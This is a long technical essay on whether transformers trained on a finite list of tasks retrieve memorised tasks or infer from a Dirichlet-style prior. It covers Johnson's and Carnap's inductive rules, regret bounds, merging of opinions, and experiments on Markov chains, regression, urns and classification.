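These weights only partly support the claim in Park and colleagues' appendix that the estimate soon becomes frequentist, meaning that it relies on observed frequencies alone. The claim is right for single-symbol counts, where a prior of ten pseudo-counts has a weight of only 2.4% against 400 observations, and for two-state chains, where the prior's weight is 1% after 400 symbols. For the ten-state chains of the main experiments, the context has more weight than the prior after 100 symbols, but the forecast is far from frequentist even at 400, because a matrix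 has 90 free entries and 400 symbols supply only about four transitions for each.

As an illustration, Park and colleagues gave their networks a context that repeated the states 0, 1, 2 over and over. Such a chain is far from a typical draw from the flat prior, in which a row gives more than 0.9 to a single symbol about once in 100 million draws. Networks in the bigram inference phase continued the pattern correctly when the most probable symbol was always taken as the next one. The count formula is enough to do this after one visit to each state, because it then gives the symbol that followed a probability of 2/11 and every other symbol 1/11. Even after 133 visits to each state, or about 400 symbols of the pattern, the formula gives the correct symbol 0.94, while the observed frequency is 1. The demonstration therefore shows that the context can determine which symbol ranks first, but not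 that the prior's influence has disappeared.

### From Laplace to Carnap

*W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (Zabell, 1984) traces the count formula for one row to Laplace, who in 1778 extended the flat prior on a coin's bias to any number of outcomes. For two outcomes, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession, (n_j + 1)/(n + 2). He justified the flat prior by the principle of insufficient reason, which treats values as equally likely when nothing favours one over another.

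By the late nineteenth century that principle was under heavy criticism. According to Zabell, Edgeworth and Pearson instead defended the flat prior by arguing that experience and background information often made it approximately right. This is close to the population reading, except that the world produces the population instead of the experimenters' code. This defense also allows other priors, and the actuary G. F. Hardy and the mathematician W. A. Whitworth soon proposed the family of beta distributions, which are Dirichlet distributions with two outcomes.

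Bruno de Finetti's theorem removed the need to start by assuming an unknown bias. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if reordering its outcomes never changes their probability, and anyone whose probabilities have this property forecasts as if there were a fixed unknown bias with some prior over it. Diaconis and Freedman's *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (1980) extends this result to chains by replacing exchangeability with Markov exchangeability, a condition that unigram retrieval does not satisfy. Zaman's *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (1986) proves an approximate version for finite sequences, showing that a short stretch of a longer stationary, Markov exchangeable sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains.

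These theorems guarantee that a prior exists but don't determine its form, and a finite list satisfies them as well as a Dirichlet distribution does. *Countable Partially Exchangeable Mixtures* (Prosdocimi and Finesso, 2013) uses a class of hidden Markov models to characterise the sequences whose prior is supported on a countable set of chains. A list of N chains fits this description, since the hidden state can record which chain is running and stay fixed throughout the sequence. Symmetry therefore isn't enough to distinguish retrieval from inference.

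The Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson's sufficientness postulate, published in 1932 after his death, requires the forecast for an outcome to depend only on how often that outcome has occurred and on the total number of observations, not on how the remaining observations divide among the other outcomes. If there are at least three outcomes, the observations are exchangeable, and every sequence has positive probability, the postulate implies that the prior must be Dirichlet.

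The core of the proof is short. Fix the total n and let f(n_i) be the forecast for an outcome seen n_i times, with the same function for every outcome. The forecasts must sum to one for every set of counts. Moving one observation from outcome j to outcome i must leave the sum unchanged, so

$$f(n_i+1)-f(n_i)=f(n_j)-f(n_j-1) .$$

The left side depends only on n_i and the right side only on n_j. We can vary the two counts separately because the remaining observations can fall on a third outcome. Both sides must therefore equal the same constant, so f is linear in the count. If the slope is positive, the sum condition gives f = (n_i + α)/(n + kα), and exchangeability then requires the same α at every n. If the slope is zero, the draws are independent and we can learn nothing from them. Drawing without replacement from a finite urn gives a negative slope, which is impossible for an infinite sequence.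 With only two outcomes, n_j is always n − n_i, so the argument fails and we have to assume that f is linear.

Retrieval violates the postulate. Suppose two dice with outcomes A, B and C are equally likely, one with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other with 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Retrieval forecasts A with probability 0.5 after a single B and 0.25 after a single C, although A has occurred zero times in one draw in both cases. The count formula gives 0.25 both times. Bacallado, Battiston and colleagues (2017), in *Sufficientness Postulates for Gibbs-Type Priors and Hierarchical Generalizations*, credit Johnson with an early example of choosing a prior by the properties of its forecasts. This approach suits a trained network because log loss constrains only the forecasts. An experimenter could hold one symbol's count fixed, change the others, and see whether the forecast for that symbol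 changes. For chains, the counts would be those of a single row, and Walker and Muliere credit Zabell with extending the postulate in 1995 to recurrent sequences with the Markov form of the symmetry.

Johnson's postulate leaves α open. His earlier "combination postulate" of 1924 had fixed it at 1 by assuming that all possible sets of counts are equally likely. Rudolf Carnap, apparently unaware of Johnson, repeated both steps. In 1945 he derived the pseudo-count of 1 from the equal probability of all sets of counts, and in 1952 he replaced it with a "continuum of inductive methods", which in the notation used here is

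$$\frac{n_i+\lambda/k}{n+\lambda} .$$

Carnap's λ is the total of the pseudo-counts, kα, so pseudo-counts of 1 give λ = k, which is 10 for each row of a ten-state chain. At λ = 0 the forecast is the observed frequency, and as λ grows without limit, the forecast approaches 1/k whatever the evidence.

Carnap treated such a rule as part of a linguistic framework that an inquirer adopts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* warns against simply equating it with a Bayesian's degrees of belief. The two-stage experiment leaves much less to choice, because the code that draws the rows fixes the best λ for novel chains, and a network with a different λ would have a measurably higher loss on those chains.

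### Symmetry and independent rows

The prior over whole matrices makes two assumptions that are not visible in the single-row formula. First, it is symmetric between symbols, so relabelling them leaves the prior unchanged and none is more likely than another before the context begins. Second, the rows are independent, so transitions out of one state provide no evidence about transitions out of another.

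Suppose nine of ten states have each occurred many times, and A has nearly always followed them. The tenth state now appears for the first time. The count formula gives A a probability of 1/10, the same as every other symbol. This is correct for Park and colleagues' chains, because the generating code draws the tenth row independently of the other nine, so A's frequency in those rows is a coincidence. The same forecast would be poor for English text, where some words are common after almost any word. When Feder and Urbanke trained networks on chains whose rows share a preference for certain symbols, the networks used the other rows. After 64 symbols, their forecasts for a newly met state beat a uniform forecast by 0.793 bits.

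Philosophers call this the problem of analogical inference, in which evidence about one kind of thing bears on a similar kind. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, says that Carnap largely left the problem open and proposes a solution based on de Finetti's symmetries.

If α is unknown, one row can also provide evidence about another even when no symbol is favoured. Johnson's rule does not use the number of symbols that have occurred once, twice or not at all, and the statistician I. J. Good objected that these "frequencies of frequencies" can be informative. He recommended mixtures of symmetric Dirichlet distributions, which amounts to putting a prior on α. Under such a mixture, if nine rows each lead almost always to a single symbol, and that symbol differs from row to row, this is evidence for a small α. The forecast for a new tenth state is still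 uniform, but after one visit, the probability that the same symbol follows again is 0.55 if α is 0.1, compared with 0.18 under the flat prior.

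## When the two priors agree and when they cannot

A wrong pseudo-count distorts a predictor's forecasts for a while, but a long enough context corrects them. Replacing the Dirichlet distribution with a list of training tasks can cause errors that no context corrects, because the predictor can never infer a task that the list leaves out. On a listed task, though, the list gives better forecasts than the Dirichlet distribution.

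We can compare the two predictors by their *regret*, Feder and Urbanke's term for a predictor's expected extra log loss over a forecaster who already knows the task. We can measure it for one symbol or add it up over a context.

### The cost of identifying a listed task

The posterior predictive is a ratio of sequence probabilities, so when we add up its log losses over a context, everything cancels except minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole context. Under the discrete prior, that probability is the sum of p_l P_l(x₁…x_t) over the listed tasks, where P_l is the probability under task l. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true task m:

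$$-\log_2\sum_{l=1}^{N}p_l\,P_l(x_{1:t})\;\le\;-\log_2 P_m(x_{1:t})+\log_2\frac{1}{p_m} .$$

The first term on the right is the loss of the forecaster who knows the task. Retrieval therefore adds at most log₂(1/p_m) bits to that loss in total, however long the context. If the N tasks are equally likely, this bound is log₂ N, which is 6 bits for 64 tasks and 11 bits for 2,048.

Park and colleagues use some chains much more often than others, so the limit varies between chains. With N = 2,048, it is typically about 8 bits for the most common chain and 22 bits for the rarest. The average over training sequences is 10.4 bits. Retrieval incurs nearly all of this loss in the first few dozen symbols.

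### The cost of estimating parameters

With a continuous prior, the total extra log loss from not knowing the task has no such limit. After t tosses of a coin, the observed frequency of heads typically differs from the true bias by an amount proportional to 1/√t, so the context isn't enough to distinguish biases closer together than that. This leaves about √t distinguishable biases between 0 and 1, and a uniform prior gives the small range around each one a probability of about 1/√t. Only biases in the range around the true one still contribute much to the probability of the context, so the total extra log loss is about log₂ √t, or ½ log₂ t, much as it would be for a list of √t equally likely coins.

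With d parameters, there are about √t distinguishable values of each one, or t^(d/2) combinations, and the total cost grows as

$$\tfrac d2\log_2 t+\text{constant} .$$

Feder and Urbanke state this result for any smooth family of tasks whose prior is positive everywhere, with a constant that depends on how much prior probability lies near the true task. Each doubling of the context eventually adds d/2 bits, which is 45 bits for a ten-state chain with 90 free parameters.

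The word "eventually" matters because 400 symbols is a short context for 90 parameters. If the chain visits its ten states equally often, the exact excess log loss of the count formula is about 95 bits over the first 400 symbols and another 36 over the next 400. Without its constant, the formula (d/2) log₂ t gives 389 bits for the first 400, so it is a guide to how the loss grows but not to its total.

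With N = 2,048, a network trained on the list could therefore still save about 84 bits over 400 symbols from a listed chain, or 0.21 bits per symbol, by switching from inference to retrieval.

The same calculation gives the gap of about 2.3 bits between Feder and Urbanke's two coin priors. Over the 257 tosses of a test sequence from a coin of bias 0.8, the prior over the two biases 0.2 and 0.8 has a total log loss 1 bit higher than that of a predictor that knows the bias. For the uniform prior, the difference is 3.28 bits.

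### Tasks with zero prior probability

A task with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability after any context. The uniform prior gives zero probability to each individual bias, but it gives positive probability to every interval around the true bias, however narrow, so the posterior can still concentrate there. The true task only has to lie in the prior's support, and the support of a prior over a finite list of tasks contains only those tasks.

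Suppose the list still contains the biases 0.2 and 0.8, but the true bias is 0.6. With 60% heads, the odds on the 0.8 coin double every two and a half tosses on average, so retrieval becomes practically certain that the bias is 0.8 while the context shows 60% heads. From then on, every toss costs

$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.8}+0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.2}=0.151\ \text{bits} .$$

Under the uniform prior, the cost per toss is about 0.72/t and falls towards zero. After 256 tosses, it is 0.0028 bits. The total costs over 256 tosses are:

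| True bias | List of 0.2 and 0.8 | Uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.6 | 39.6 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 0.5 | 70.6 bits | 3.0 bits |

The choice of 0.8 over 0.2 follows a general rule. Each new symbol changes the log odds between two listed tasks by the difference in their log losses. On average, this is the difference between their KL divergences from the true task. The posterior therefore concentrates on the listed task with the smallest divergence, and that divergence is the average excess log loss per symbol from then on. For Markov chains, the divergence is an average over the rows of the transition matrix, weighted by how often the true chain visits each state.

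Statisticians have proved much more general versions for misspecified models. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values that he called the asymptotic carrier. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior concentrates near the points of the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

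Berk also pointed out that the carrier may contain several points and that the posterior need not converge to any fixed distribution over them. For example, a fair coin is equally far from the two listed coins, 0.2 and 0.8, so the odds between them follow a random walk with no drift. Retrieval's posterior puts nearly all its weight on one coin, later on the other, and never settles. Its expected excess loss is then close to 0.322 bits on most tosses, although its forecast before the first toss was exactly right at 1/2.

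Feder and Urbanke tested the unlisted coin on trained networks, using a true bias of 0.4, the mirror image of 0.6. After 256 tosses, the network trained on the two biases had an excess loss of 0.130 bits per toss, compared with 0.151 for the exact predictor. The network trained on uniformly drawn biases matched its exact predictor at 0.0028. The first network could do somewhat better than the theory predicts because a 0.4 coin produces contexts that almost never occurred in its training, but it still had most of the error that the list implies.

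A continuous prior can also exclude the truth. In another experiment by Feder and Urbanke, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of coordinates, which have eight values each and follow independent chains. The prior is continuous over the two 8 × 8 matrices but gives zero probability to any 64 × 64 matrix that doesn't split into two such chains. Feder and Urbanke then relabelled the symbols at random, which hides the split. For one group of test chains, they calculated from the source alone that the exact predictor's loss would level off at 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was 2.299 bits and a trained transformer's was 2.309. The lasting loss therefore comes from the gap in the prior's support, and a finite list is the extreme case because it leaves out nearly all possible matrices.

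Excluding tasks can also help when the truth is outside both supports. Neither coin prior allows for a bias that changes partway through. If a coin has bias 0.2 for 64 tosses and 0.8 for the next 192, the uniform prior estimates a bias of about 0.65 from the mixed record, and its exact excess loss on the next toss is 0.081 bits. The excess loss under the two-bias list is less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, because the later tosses outweigh the earlier ones and the list has no bias between 0.2 and 0.8. But if the change comes after 128 of the 256 tosses, the two halves balance and the list has the higher excess loss, 0.569 bits compared with 0.280.

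### When forecasts merge

Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that two forecasters with different priors will come to agree under a condition called absolute continuity. In QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a forecaster P dominates a forecaster Q if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Their forecasts then merge with probability one according to Q, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. If each dominates the other, both expect their forecasts to merge.

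Two Dirichlet priors with different pseudo-counts meet the condition in both directions because each has a positive density over all transition matrices with no zero entries. Forecasts made with pseudo-counts of 1 and 0.1 therefore merge, although merging may take thousands of symbols.

A list prior dominates each task on the list because, by the inequality used for the log₂ N bound, it gives every event at least p_m times its probability under task m. On a listed task, retrieval therefore merges with the truth in the strong sense of the theorem.

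Neither the list prior nor the Dirichlet prior dominates the other. The long-run transition frequencies in an infinite sequence from a chain give the chain's transition matrix. These frequencies match one of the N listed matrices with probability 1 under the list prior and probability 0 under the Dirichlet prior. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the two predictors will agree, and on a novel task their predictions continue to differ.

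When the task is one of the training tasks, the two priors' forecasts of the next symbol converge, because both approach the true probability. The priors still disagree about the infinite sequence of future symbols. If a coin has bias 0.8, its long-run share of heads is exactly 0.8 with probability 1, but the uniform prior gives this event probability 0 after any finite context. Their total excess loss also differs, approaching a limit under the prior over training tasks but growing without stopping, though ever more slowly, under the continuous prior.

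A single long sequence can be enough to distinguish priors that exclude each other in this way. Feder and Urbanke trained networks on a mixture of three families of chains and asked whether unlimited data would reveal which family had produced a sequence. It would for the family of paired coordinates, because matrices of that form have probability zero under the other two. Those two families mostly have overlapping continuous priors, so even an endless sequence may not reveal which of them produced it. By the same reasoning, a long enough context would reveal whether a chain came from the training list or was a new draw from the Dirichlet distribution, and a predictor whose prior combines the two can use this information.

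### Why more context can make retrieval worse

Park and colleagues found that retrieval's forecasts for novel chains get worse as the context grows, even though retrieval gets better at finding the nearest listed task. To explain this, they ran a simulation in which they drew a new chain, then measured its KL divergence from the mean of the task distribution and from the nearest member of a large set of other draws. They did this for several list lengths and numbers of states, with 30 random seeds.

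When the chains have few states, the nearest listed chain is closer to the new chain than the mean is. As the number of states rises, the divergence from the nearest listed chain grows quickly, while the divergence from the mean grows much less. Beyond some number of states the mean is closer, and lengthening the list changes this only slightly. With little context, retrieval averages over the whole list, so its forecast is close to the mean. As the context grows, retrieval narrows to a single listed chain, which, with this many states, predicts the new chain less well than the mean does.

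Two independent draws deviate from the mean in different ways, so using a listed chain to predict a new one adds the listed chain's deviation to the error. Averaging over the list removes it. A listed chain is a better predictor than the average only if it happens to deviate in the same way as the new chain. Such a match is easy to find with one parameter, but with 90 the chain has to match in all ten rows at once.

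For ten-state chains with rows drawn from the flat prior, predicting a new chain with the mean, which gives every symbol probability 1/10, has an average excess loss of 0.54 bits per symbol. Using a randomly chosen listed chain instead raises the average to 1.30 bits. For the nearest listed chain, a rough large-deviation estimate is 0.9 bits with N = 64 and 0.7 bits with N = 2,048. By the same estimate, a list would need about a million chains for its nearest member to predict as well as the mean.

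Retrieval on a novel chain with N = 2,048 therefore starts at about 0.54 bits per symbol and rises towards 0.7. Inference also starts at 0.54 but falls to about 0.12 after 400 symbols, the number Park and colleagues use in their tests.

The two-coin list has this problem even with one parameter. If the true bias is 0.6, predicting with the list's average bias of 0.5 gives an excess loss of 0.029 bits per toss, compared with 0.151 for the nearest listed coin. But in one dimension, a longer list soon fixes this. If the list contained the 19 biases 0.05, 0.10, and so on up to 0.95, a coin with a bias near one half would always be within 0.025 of a listed one, and the excess loss remaining after many tosses would be less than 0.002 bits per toss.

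### How long the list must be

As N grows, a list of random draws approaches the distribution that produced it, so the retrieval predictor approaches the inference predictor. If a network trained on a long list handles novel tasks well, one simple explanation is that the list may be so dense that the two predictors are practically the same, and the network is just doing what is optimal for its training data. Whether this is plausible depends on how large N must be for the predictors to be that close.

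The cost bounds give a heuristic. A context of length t distinguishes about t^(d/2) different tasks, and for retrieval to imitate inference, the list needs a member close to nearly every one of them. Setting log₂ N equal to (d/2) log₂ t gives

$$N\approx t^{\,d/2} .$$

For a context of 400 symbols:

| Task | Free parameters d | List length t^(d/2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin | 1 | 20 |
| Two-state chain | 2 | 400 |
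| Three-state chain | 6 | 64 million |
| Ten-state chain | 90 | about 10¹¹⁷ |

The last figure is much too high because it leaves out the constant in the formula for the number of bits. The exact value is about 95 bits, which gives a list of 2⁹⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁸, chains. This is still far more than the nearly 14 million sequences on which Park and colleagues trained each standard network.

The same calculation in reverse gives the length of context that a given list can cover. The count formula's total excess loss reaches 6 bits after about a dozen symbols and 11 bits after about two dozen, so a list of 64 or 2,048 ten-state chains can stand in for the Dirichlet prior only over roughly those lengths. After that, the context contains more information about the chain than the 6 or 11 bits needed to identify one in the list.

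Part of this doesn't depend on the heuristic. The listed chains are draws from the Dirichlet distribution, so the count formula incurs about 95 extra bits of loss over 400 symbols from a typical listed chain, while retrieval incurs at most about 11 with N = 2,048. Two predictors whose total losses differ by more than 80 bits on the same sequences can't be approximately the same.

For two-state chains, the argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Park and colleagues report that networks trained on such chains hardly ever show bigram inference, even with N = 2,048, and they attribute this to how easily a network can memorise small matrices. But 2,048 is about five times the 400 that the heuristic requires, so bigram retrieval and bigram inference should give nearly the same forecasts. The choice of label therefore makes little practical difference, and the network's forecasts for novel chains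 should be good under either.

With ten states, the distinction between the two priors matters. Networks in the same study begin to predict novel chains about as well as listed ones once N exceeds roughly 64, but the list is far too sparse to explain this, even at N = 2,048. The optimal predictor for those training sequences is still retrieval, which would lose about 0.7 bits per symbol on a novel chain. A network that comes close to the count formula's 0.12 bits has a higher training loss than the optimum, so the explanation must involve what the network can represent or the solution its training has reached so far.

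## Experiments on small transformers

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a finite list of linear regression tasks. When the list was long enough, the networks predicted novel tasks about as well as ridge regression does, although retrieving tasks from the list would have given a lower training loss. Later experiments showed the same behaviour with Markov chains, urns and a classification problem, but it often disappears with further training.

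Because the experimenters know the prior, they can measure how far a network's forecasts are from those of each exact predictor. These distances show which predictor a network resembles on the test contexts, but not how the network arrives at its forecasts or what a model trained on ordinary text would do.

### A threshold in linear regression

In the main experiments of Raventós and colleagues, each task is a vector of eight regression weights, and each sequence contains 16 examples. The standard network has eight layers and trains on 128 million sequences, regardless of the number of training tasks, N. This gives 2 million sequences per task when N = 64 and about 3,900 when N = 32,768.

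With up to about 64 tasks in the list, the network's error on listed tasks is close to that of retrieval, which is the lowest possible, and its error on novel tasks is well above that of ridge regression. With longer lists, its errors on both kinds of task move away from those of retrieval and towards those of ridge regression. This lowers its error on novel tasks, but the network no longer reaches the minimum of its training loss on listed tasks, which is why Raventós and colleagues called it "non-Bayesian" with respect to the list.

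The change is gradual, so the error curves show no clear boundary. To look for one, the researchers kept the number of tasks N fixed and gave the network more sequences per task by doubling the batch size twice. Below about 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data moved the forecasts closer to retrieval and away from ridge regression, as expected. From 2¹⁵ tasks upwards, it moved them closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of training steps put the boundary in the same place. The researchers concluded that with unlimited data per task, the gradual change would become a jump somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, but this is an extrapolation from a few training budgets.

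A list of that length is too sparse for retrieval to imitate ridge regression. At this noise level, 16 examples carry about 22 bits of information about the weights on average, so by the same heuristic as for Markov chains, the list would need about 2²² vectors, or more than 4 million. Raventós and colleagues also computed retrieval's error directly and found that, at the threshold, it is still much higher than ridge regression's on novel tasks.

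To test whether the network might have memorised the list imprecisely, they replaced each listed vector with a Gaussian cloud centred on it and chose the cloud width that gave the lowest error on novel tasks. With 2¹³ or more tasks, the network still did better than this model of imprecise memorisation.

They also checked whether the networks had trained for too short a time. They trained a smaller, four-layer network, which has a lower threshold of between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for 2 million steps, or about a billion sequences. With short lists, its forecasts first approached ridge regression and then moved away again. The training time before this turning point grew roughly as N^0.47 for a list of N tasks, so doubling the list delayed it by about 39%. Above 2¹⁰ tasks this rule no longer held, and the forecasts were still approaching ridge regression when training ended. The learning curves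 of networks above the threshold closely resembled that of a network trained on a new weight vector for every sequence.

Ridge regression is so common that a network might learn it whatever the distribution of the weights. Raventós and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with weights drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They report that, above the threshold, the networks again learned the best predictor for the distribution that produced the tasks. This experiment is the regression counterpart of changing the Dirichlet parameter for Markov chains, and its result suggests that the networks had learned something about the task distribution rather than just a fixed smoothing rule.

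The threshold rises slowly with the number of weights in the task, from roughly 2¹⁴ for 8 weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, while the list that retrieval would need grows exponentially. Making the four-layer network wider or deeper also raises the threshold, so the larger network keeps using retrieval for longer lists. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights during training, lowers the threshold, but the networks then match ridge regression less closely.

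### Four phases in Markov chains

Park and colleagues found a much lower threshold with ten-state Markov chains. After 839 training steps, less than 1% of the full run, the error on listed chains rises slightly with N. The error on novel chains falls slowly until N reaches 64 and then drops abruptly. For larger N, the network predicts novel chains almost as well as listed ones.

But this describes only one point in training. With N = 128, the errors on both listed and novel chains drop sharply at about 600 steps. After that, the error on listed chains keeps falling while the error on novel chains starts to rise, a pattern called transience. The training loss doesn't reveal this rise because it falls throughout.

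Park and colleagues used two tests to determine which of their four algorithms a network resembled at each point. In the first, they shuffled the context, which keeps the count of each symbol but destroys the information in adjacent pairs, so it should harm only forecasts that use bigram statistics. The score is the resulting increase in the network's KL divergence from the true chain, divided by the divergence of a forecast that always gives the chain's stationary distribution. Scores are clipped to the range 0 to 1.

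The other test measures how close the network is to retrieval. It needs a second list of N random matrices that played no part in training. The network reads a context from a chain on neither list, and the experimenters estimate a transition matrix from its forecasts. They then find the nearest matrix on each list. The score is

$$1-\frac{\text{divergence from the nearest training matrix}}{\text{divergence from the nearest matrix on the second list}} ,$$

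with the same limits of 0 and 1. If the network reproduces a training matrix exactly, the score is 1. If it makes no use of the training list, neither list has an advantage, and the score should be near 0.

The main text says this test uses novel chains, but the appendix says the formula averages over sequences from listed chains. With listed chains, an accurate inference predictor would also score well above zero, because its estimate would be close to the matrix that produced the context. The test does separate inference from retrieval in the published results, so it probably used novel chains, as the main text says.

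Together, the two scores divide the combinations of N and training time into four regions, or phases. Networks went through them in different orders, depending on the length of the list:

| Number of chains N | Dominant algorithm as training proceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | Unigram inference, unigram retrieval, bigram retrieval |
| 64 | Unigram inference, bigram inference, bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | Unigram inference, bigram inference |

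A bigram algorithm always appeared after a unigram one. Bigram inference, where it appeared, did so at about the same training step for very different values of N, whereas the timing of bigram retrieval depended strongly on N. Park and colleagues saw transience mostly for lists of 32 to 1,024 chains. With 2,048 chains, bigram retrieval was not noticeable by the end of training.

Returning to retrieval lowers the training loss, because retrieval predicts listed chains better and novel chains never occur in training. But the number of sequences from each chain doesn't explain when the switch happens. With N = 64, it began after about 1,000 steps, when the network had trained on an average of 2,000 sequences per chain. With N = 2,048, the average had reached 6,700 by the end of training, and there was still no noticeable switch.

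The algorithm a network resembles can also change with the length of the context, even within a single sequence. In a network trained on 16 chains for 26,357 steps, the error on novel chains first rose as the context grew and then fell. Park and colleagues attribute such a rise to bigram retrieval, which dominates on short contexts and settles on the wrong chain, and they attribute the later fall to unigram inference.

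### Fitting a mixture of algorithms

Near the boundary between two phases, a network may match no single algorithm. For this reason Park and colleagues also fitted a weighted average of all four. If p_a is the forecast of algorithm a, they chose weights w_a to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_{\text{network}}-\sum_a w_a\,p_a\big)^2\Big],\qquad w_a\ge 0,\quad \sum_a w_a=1 .$$

They fitted the weights separately for each list length and each saved stage of training, using only sequences from listed chains. The remaining error was around 0.001 in most cases and around 0.005 at the phase boundaries.

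With N = 64, the fitted weight moves from unigram inference to bigram inference, and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to bigram retrieval. The network's error on listed chains drops sharply when bigram inference appears, then declines slowly as the weight moves to bigram retrieval. In a network with N = 128 and a different positional encoding, unigram retrieval comes first, and both bigram algorithms appear much later. This network's error on listed chains declines smoothly, so the changes are visible only in the fitted weights.

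A fit with four adjustable weights might look good whatever the network does. Park and colleagues checked this by replacing the four algorithms with four arbitrary forecasts, such as one that always gives probability 1 to state 0, and the phases disappeared. When they included all eight in the fit, the arbitrary forecasts received almost no weight. Weights fitted only on listed chains also predict how the error on novel chains rises and falls during training, which is a stronger check.

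The network's error on novel chains is always slightly lower than the weighted average predicts. Park and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the network uses retrieval more when the context comes from a listed chain, which weights that stay the same for every context can't capture. The method also needs a new set of weights for each setting. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* puts the number at more than 900 for many of its own maps of list length against training time. The fit therefore describes the networks' behavior well but doesn't explain it.

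### The prompt that repeats 0, 1, 2

A network's continuation of the repeated pattern 0, 1, 2 shows the difference between these algorithms more clearly than a KL divergence does. Park and colleagues gave the pattern to a network at several stages of training and repeatedly added its most probable next symbol to the context.

In the unigram inference phase, the network made nearly the same prediction whatever the last symbol was, so it couldn't follow the cycle. In the bigram inference phase, its accuracy rose to 100%. With further training, bigram retrieval took over, and the network predicted the next symbol from the transitions of the most similar training chain. Accuracy then fell to one third, the same as always guessing one particular symbol of the three.

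A listed chain can continue the pattern correctly only if its most probable transitions lead from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 0. A random ten-state chain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting this condition, so a list of 64 chains has about a 6% chance of containing such a chain. The network could continue the pattern earlier in training, but it lost that ability while its training loss was improving.

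### How the network changes the threshold

Park and colleagues also varied the network itself. Its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, have a large effect, as does the width of the vectors that represent each symbol:

| Network | Smallest N with a bigram inference phase |
| --- | --- |
| Feed-forward layers one sixteenth of the standard size | 32 |
| Standard | 64 |
| Learned position encoding | 256 |
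| Symbol vectors four times as wide | 1,024 |

With feed-forward layers four times the standard size, the network trained on 64 chains never showed bigram inference. Changing the number of attention heads to 1 or 16 made little difference.

A network with more capacity can store more matrices and reaches retrieval sooner, which agrees with what Raventós and colleagues saw in their smaller network. However, the effect of network size depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. When Park and colleagues trained every network for 10,000 steps, wider networks seemed better at predicting novel chains, in line with an earlier claim that this ability needs a large model. This advantage disappeared when they gave each network the same amount of computation, which let small networks train for many more steps. Small networks then reached bigram inference more efficiently.

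The threshold of 64 chains and the threshold of more than 16,000 regression tasks measure different quantities, and they come from different tasks and networks. Park and colleagues looked for the list length at which bigram inference first appears, while Raventós and colleagues looked for the length at which additional training stops moving the network towards retrieval. In the Markov experiments, transience continued up to about 1,024 chains, far above the 64 at which inference first appeared.

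### Urns, regression and classification

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) tests whether the same changes occur in other settings. The experimenters trained networks on urns with 8, 12 or 16 types of ball, on linear regression with 8, 12 or 16 weights, and on a classification problem. The lists ranged from 4 to 4,096 tasks, and most runs lasted 100,000 steps.

In the classification problem, each entry on the training list is a random vector labelled 0 or 1. A sequence contains noisy copies of many entries with their labels, followed by another noisy copy of one of them without its label. The retrieval predictor finds the label by comparing this last vector with the training list and ignores the rest of the context. The inference predictor compares it with the vectors in the context and favours the labels of the closest ones. Each sequence draws on many entries from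 the list, whereas a sequence in the urn or regression problem uses only one urn or regression vector.

To place a network between the two predictors, the paper uses a relative distance. With h for the network, G for the inference predictor, M for the retrieval predictor and d for a measure of how far apart two sets of forecasts are, it is

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right) .$$

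The score is 0 for a network that matches the inference predictor and 1 for one that matches the retrieval predictor. For regression, d is the mean squared difference, so the score can be found by projecting the network's forecasts perpendicularly onto the straight line from the inference predictor's forecasts to the retrieval predictor's. The score is the fraction of the way along that line at which the projection lands.

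Any error perpendicular to the line between the two predictors cancels out of the score, so a score of 0.5 could come from an even mixture of the two or from a network that is equally far from both and resembles neither. The paper therefore also reports the absolute distances. For urns and classification, d is a symmetrised KL divergence (the average of the divergences in the two directions), and the geometric interpretation is only approximate.

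In all three settings, longer lists moved the networks from retrieval towards inference when training time was fixed. With lists of intermediate length, more training moved them back towards retrieval. The paper illustrates this transience with 256 urns, 64 regression tasks and 512 classification items. Wider feed-forward layers again favoured retrieval. The urn experiments used a one-layer transformer, so transience can't depend on the two-layer mechanism that networks use to count transitions in Markov chains.

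The time to transience, which is the training step at which the relative distance reaches 0.5, grows faster than linearly with N. To look for transience with more urns, the experimenters had to increase training from 2 million steps at N = 256 to 10 million at N = 512. They also gradually lowered the learning rate during these runs, which made the return to retrieval more regular.

### Training beyond the threshold

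These results conflict with the claim by Raventós and colleagues that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* disputes that claim in its main text and Appendix J, mainly with evidence from urns. Even with long lists, the relative distance moves slowly towards retrieval as training continues, and the curve has the same S-shape as with shorter lists. Park and colleagues also say that the threshold they observed can rise with more training. On this view, a long list only delays the return to retrieval.

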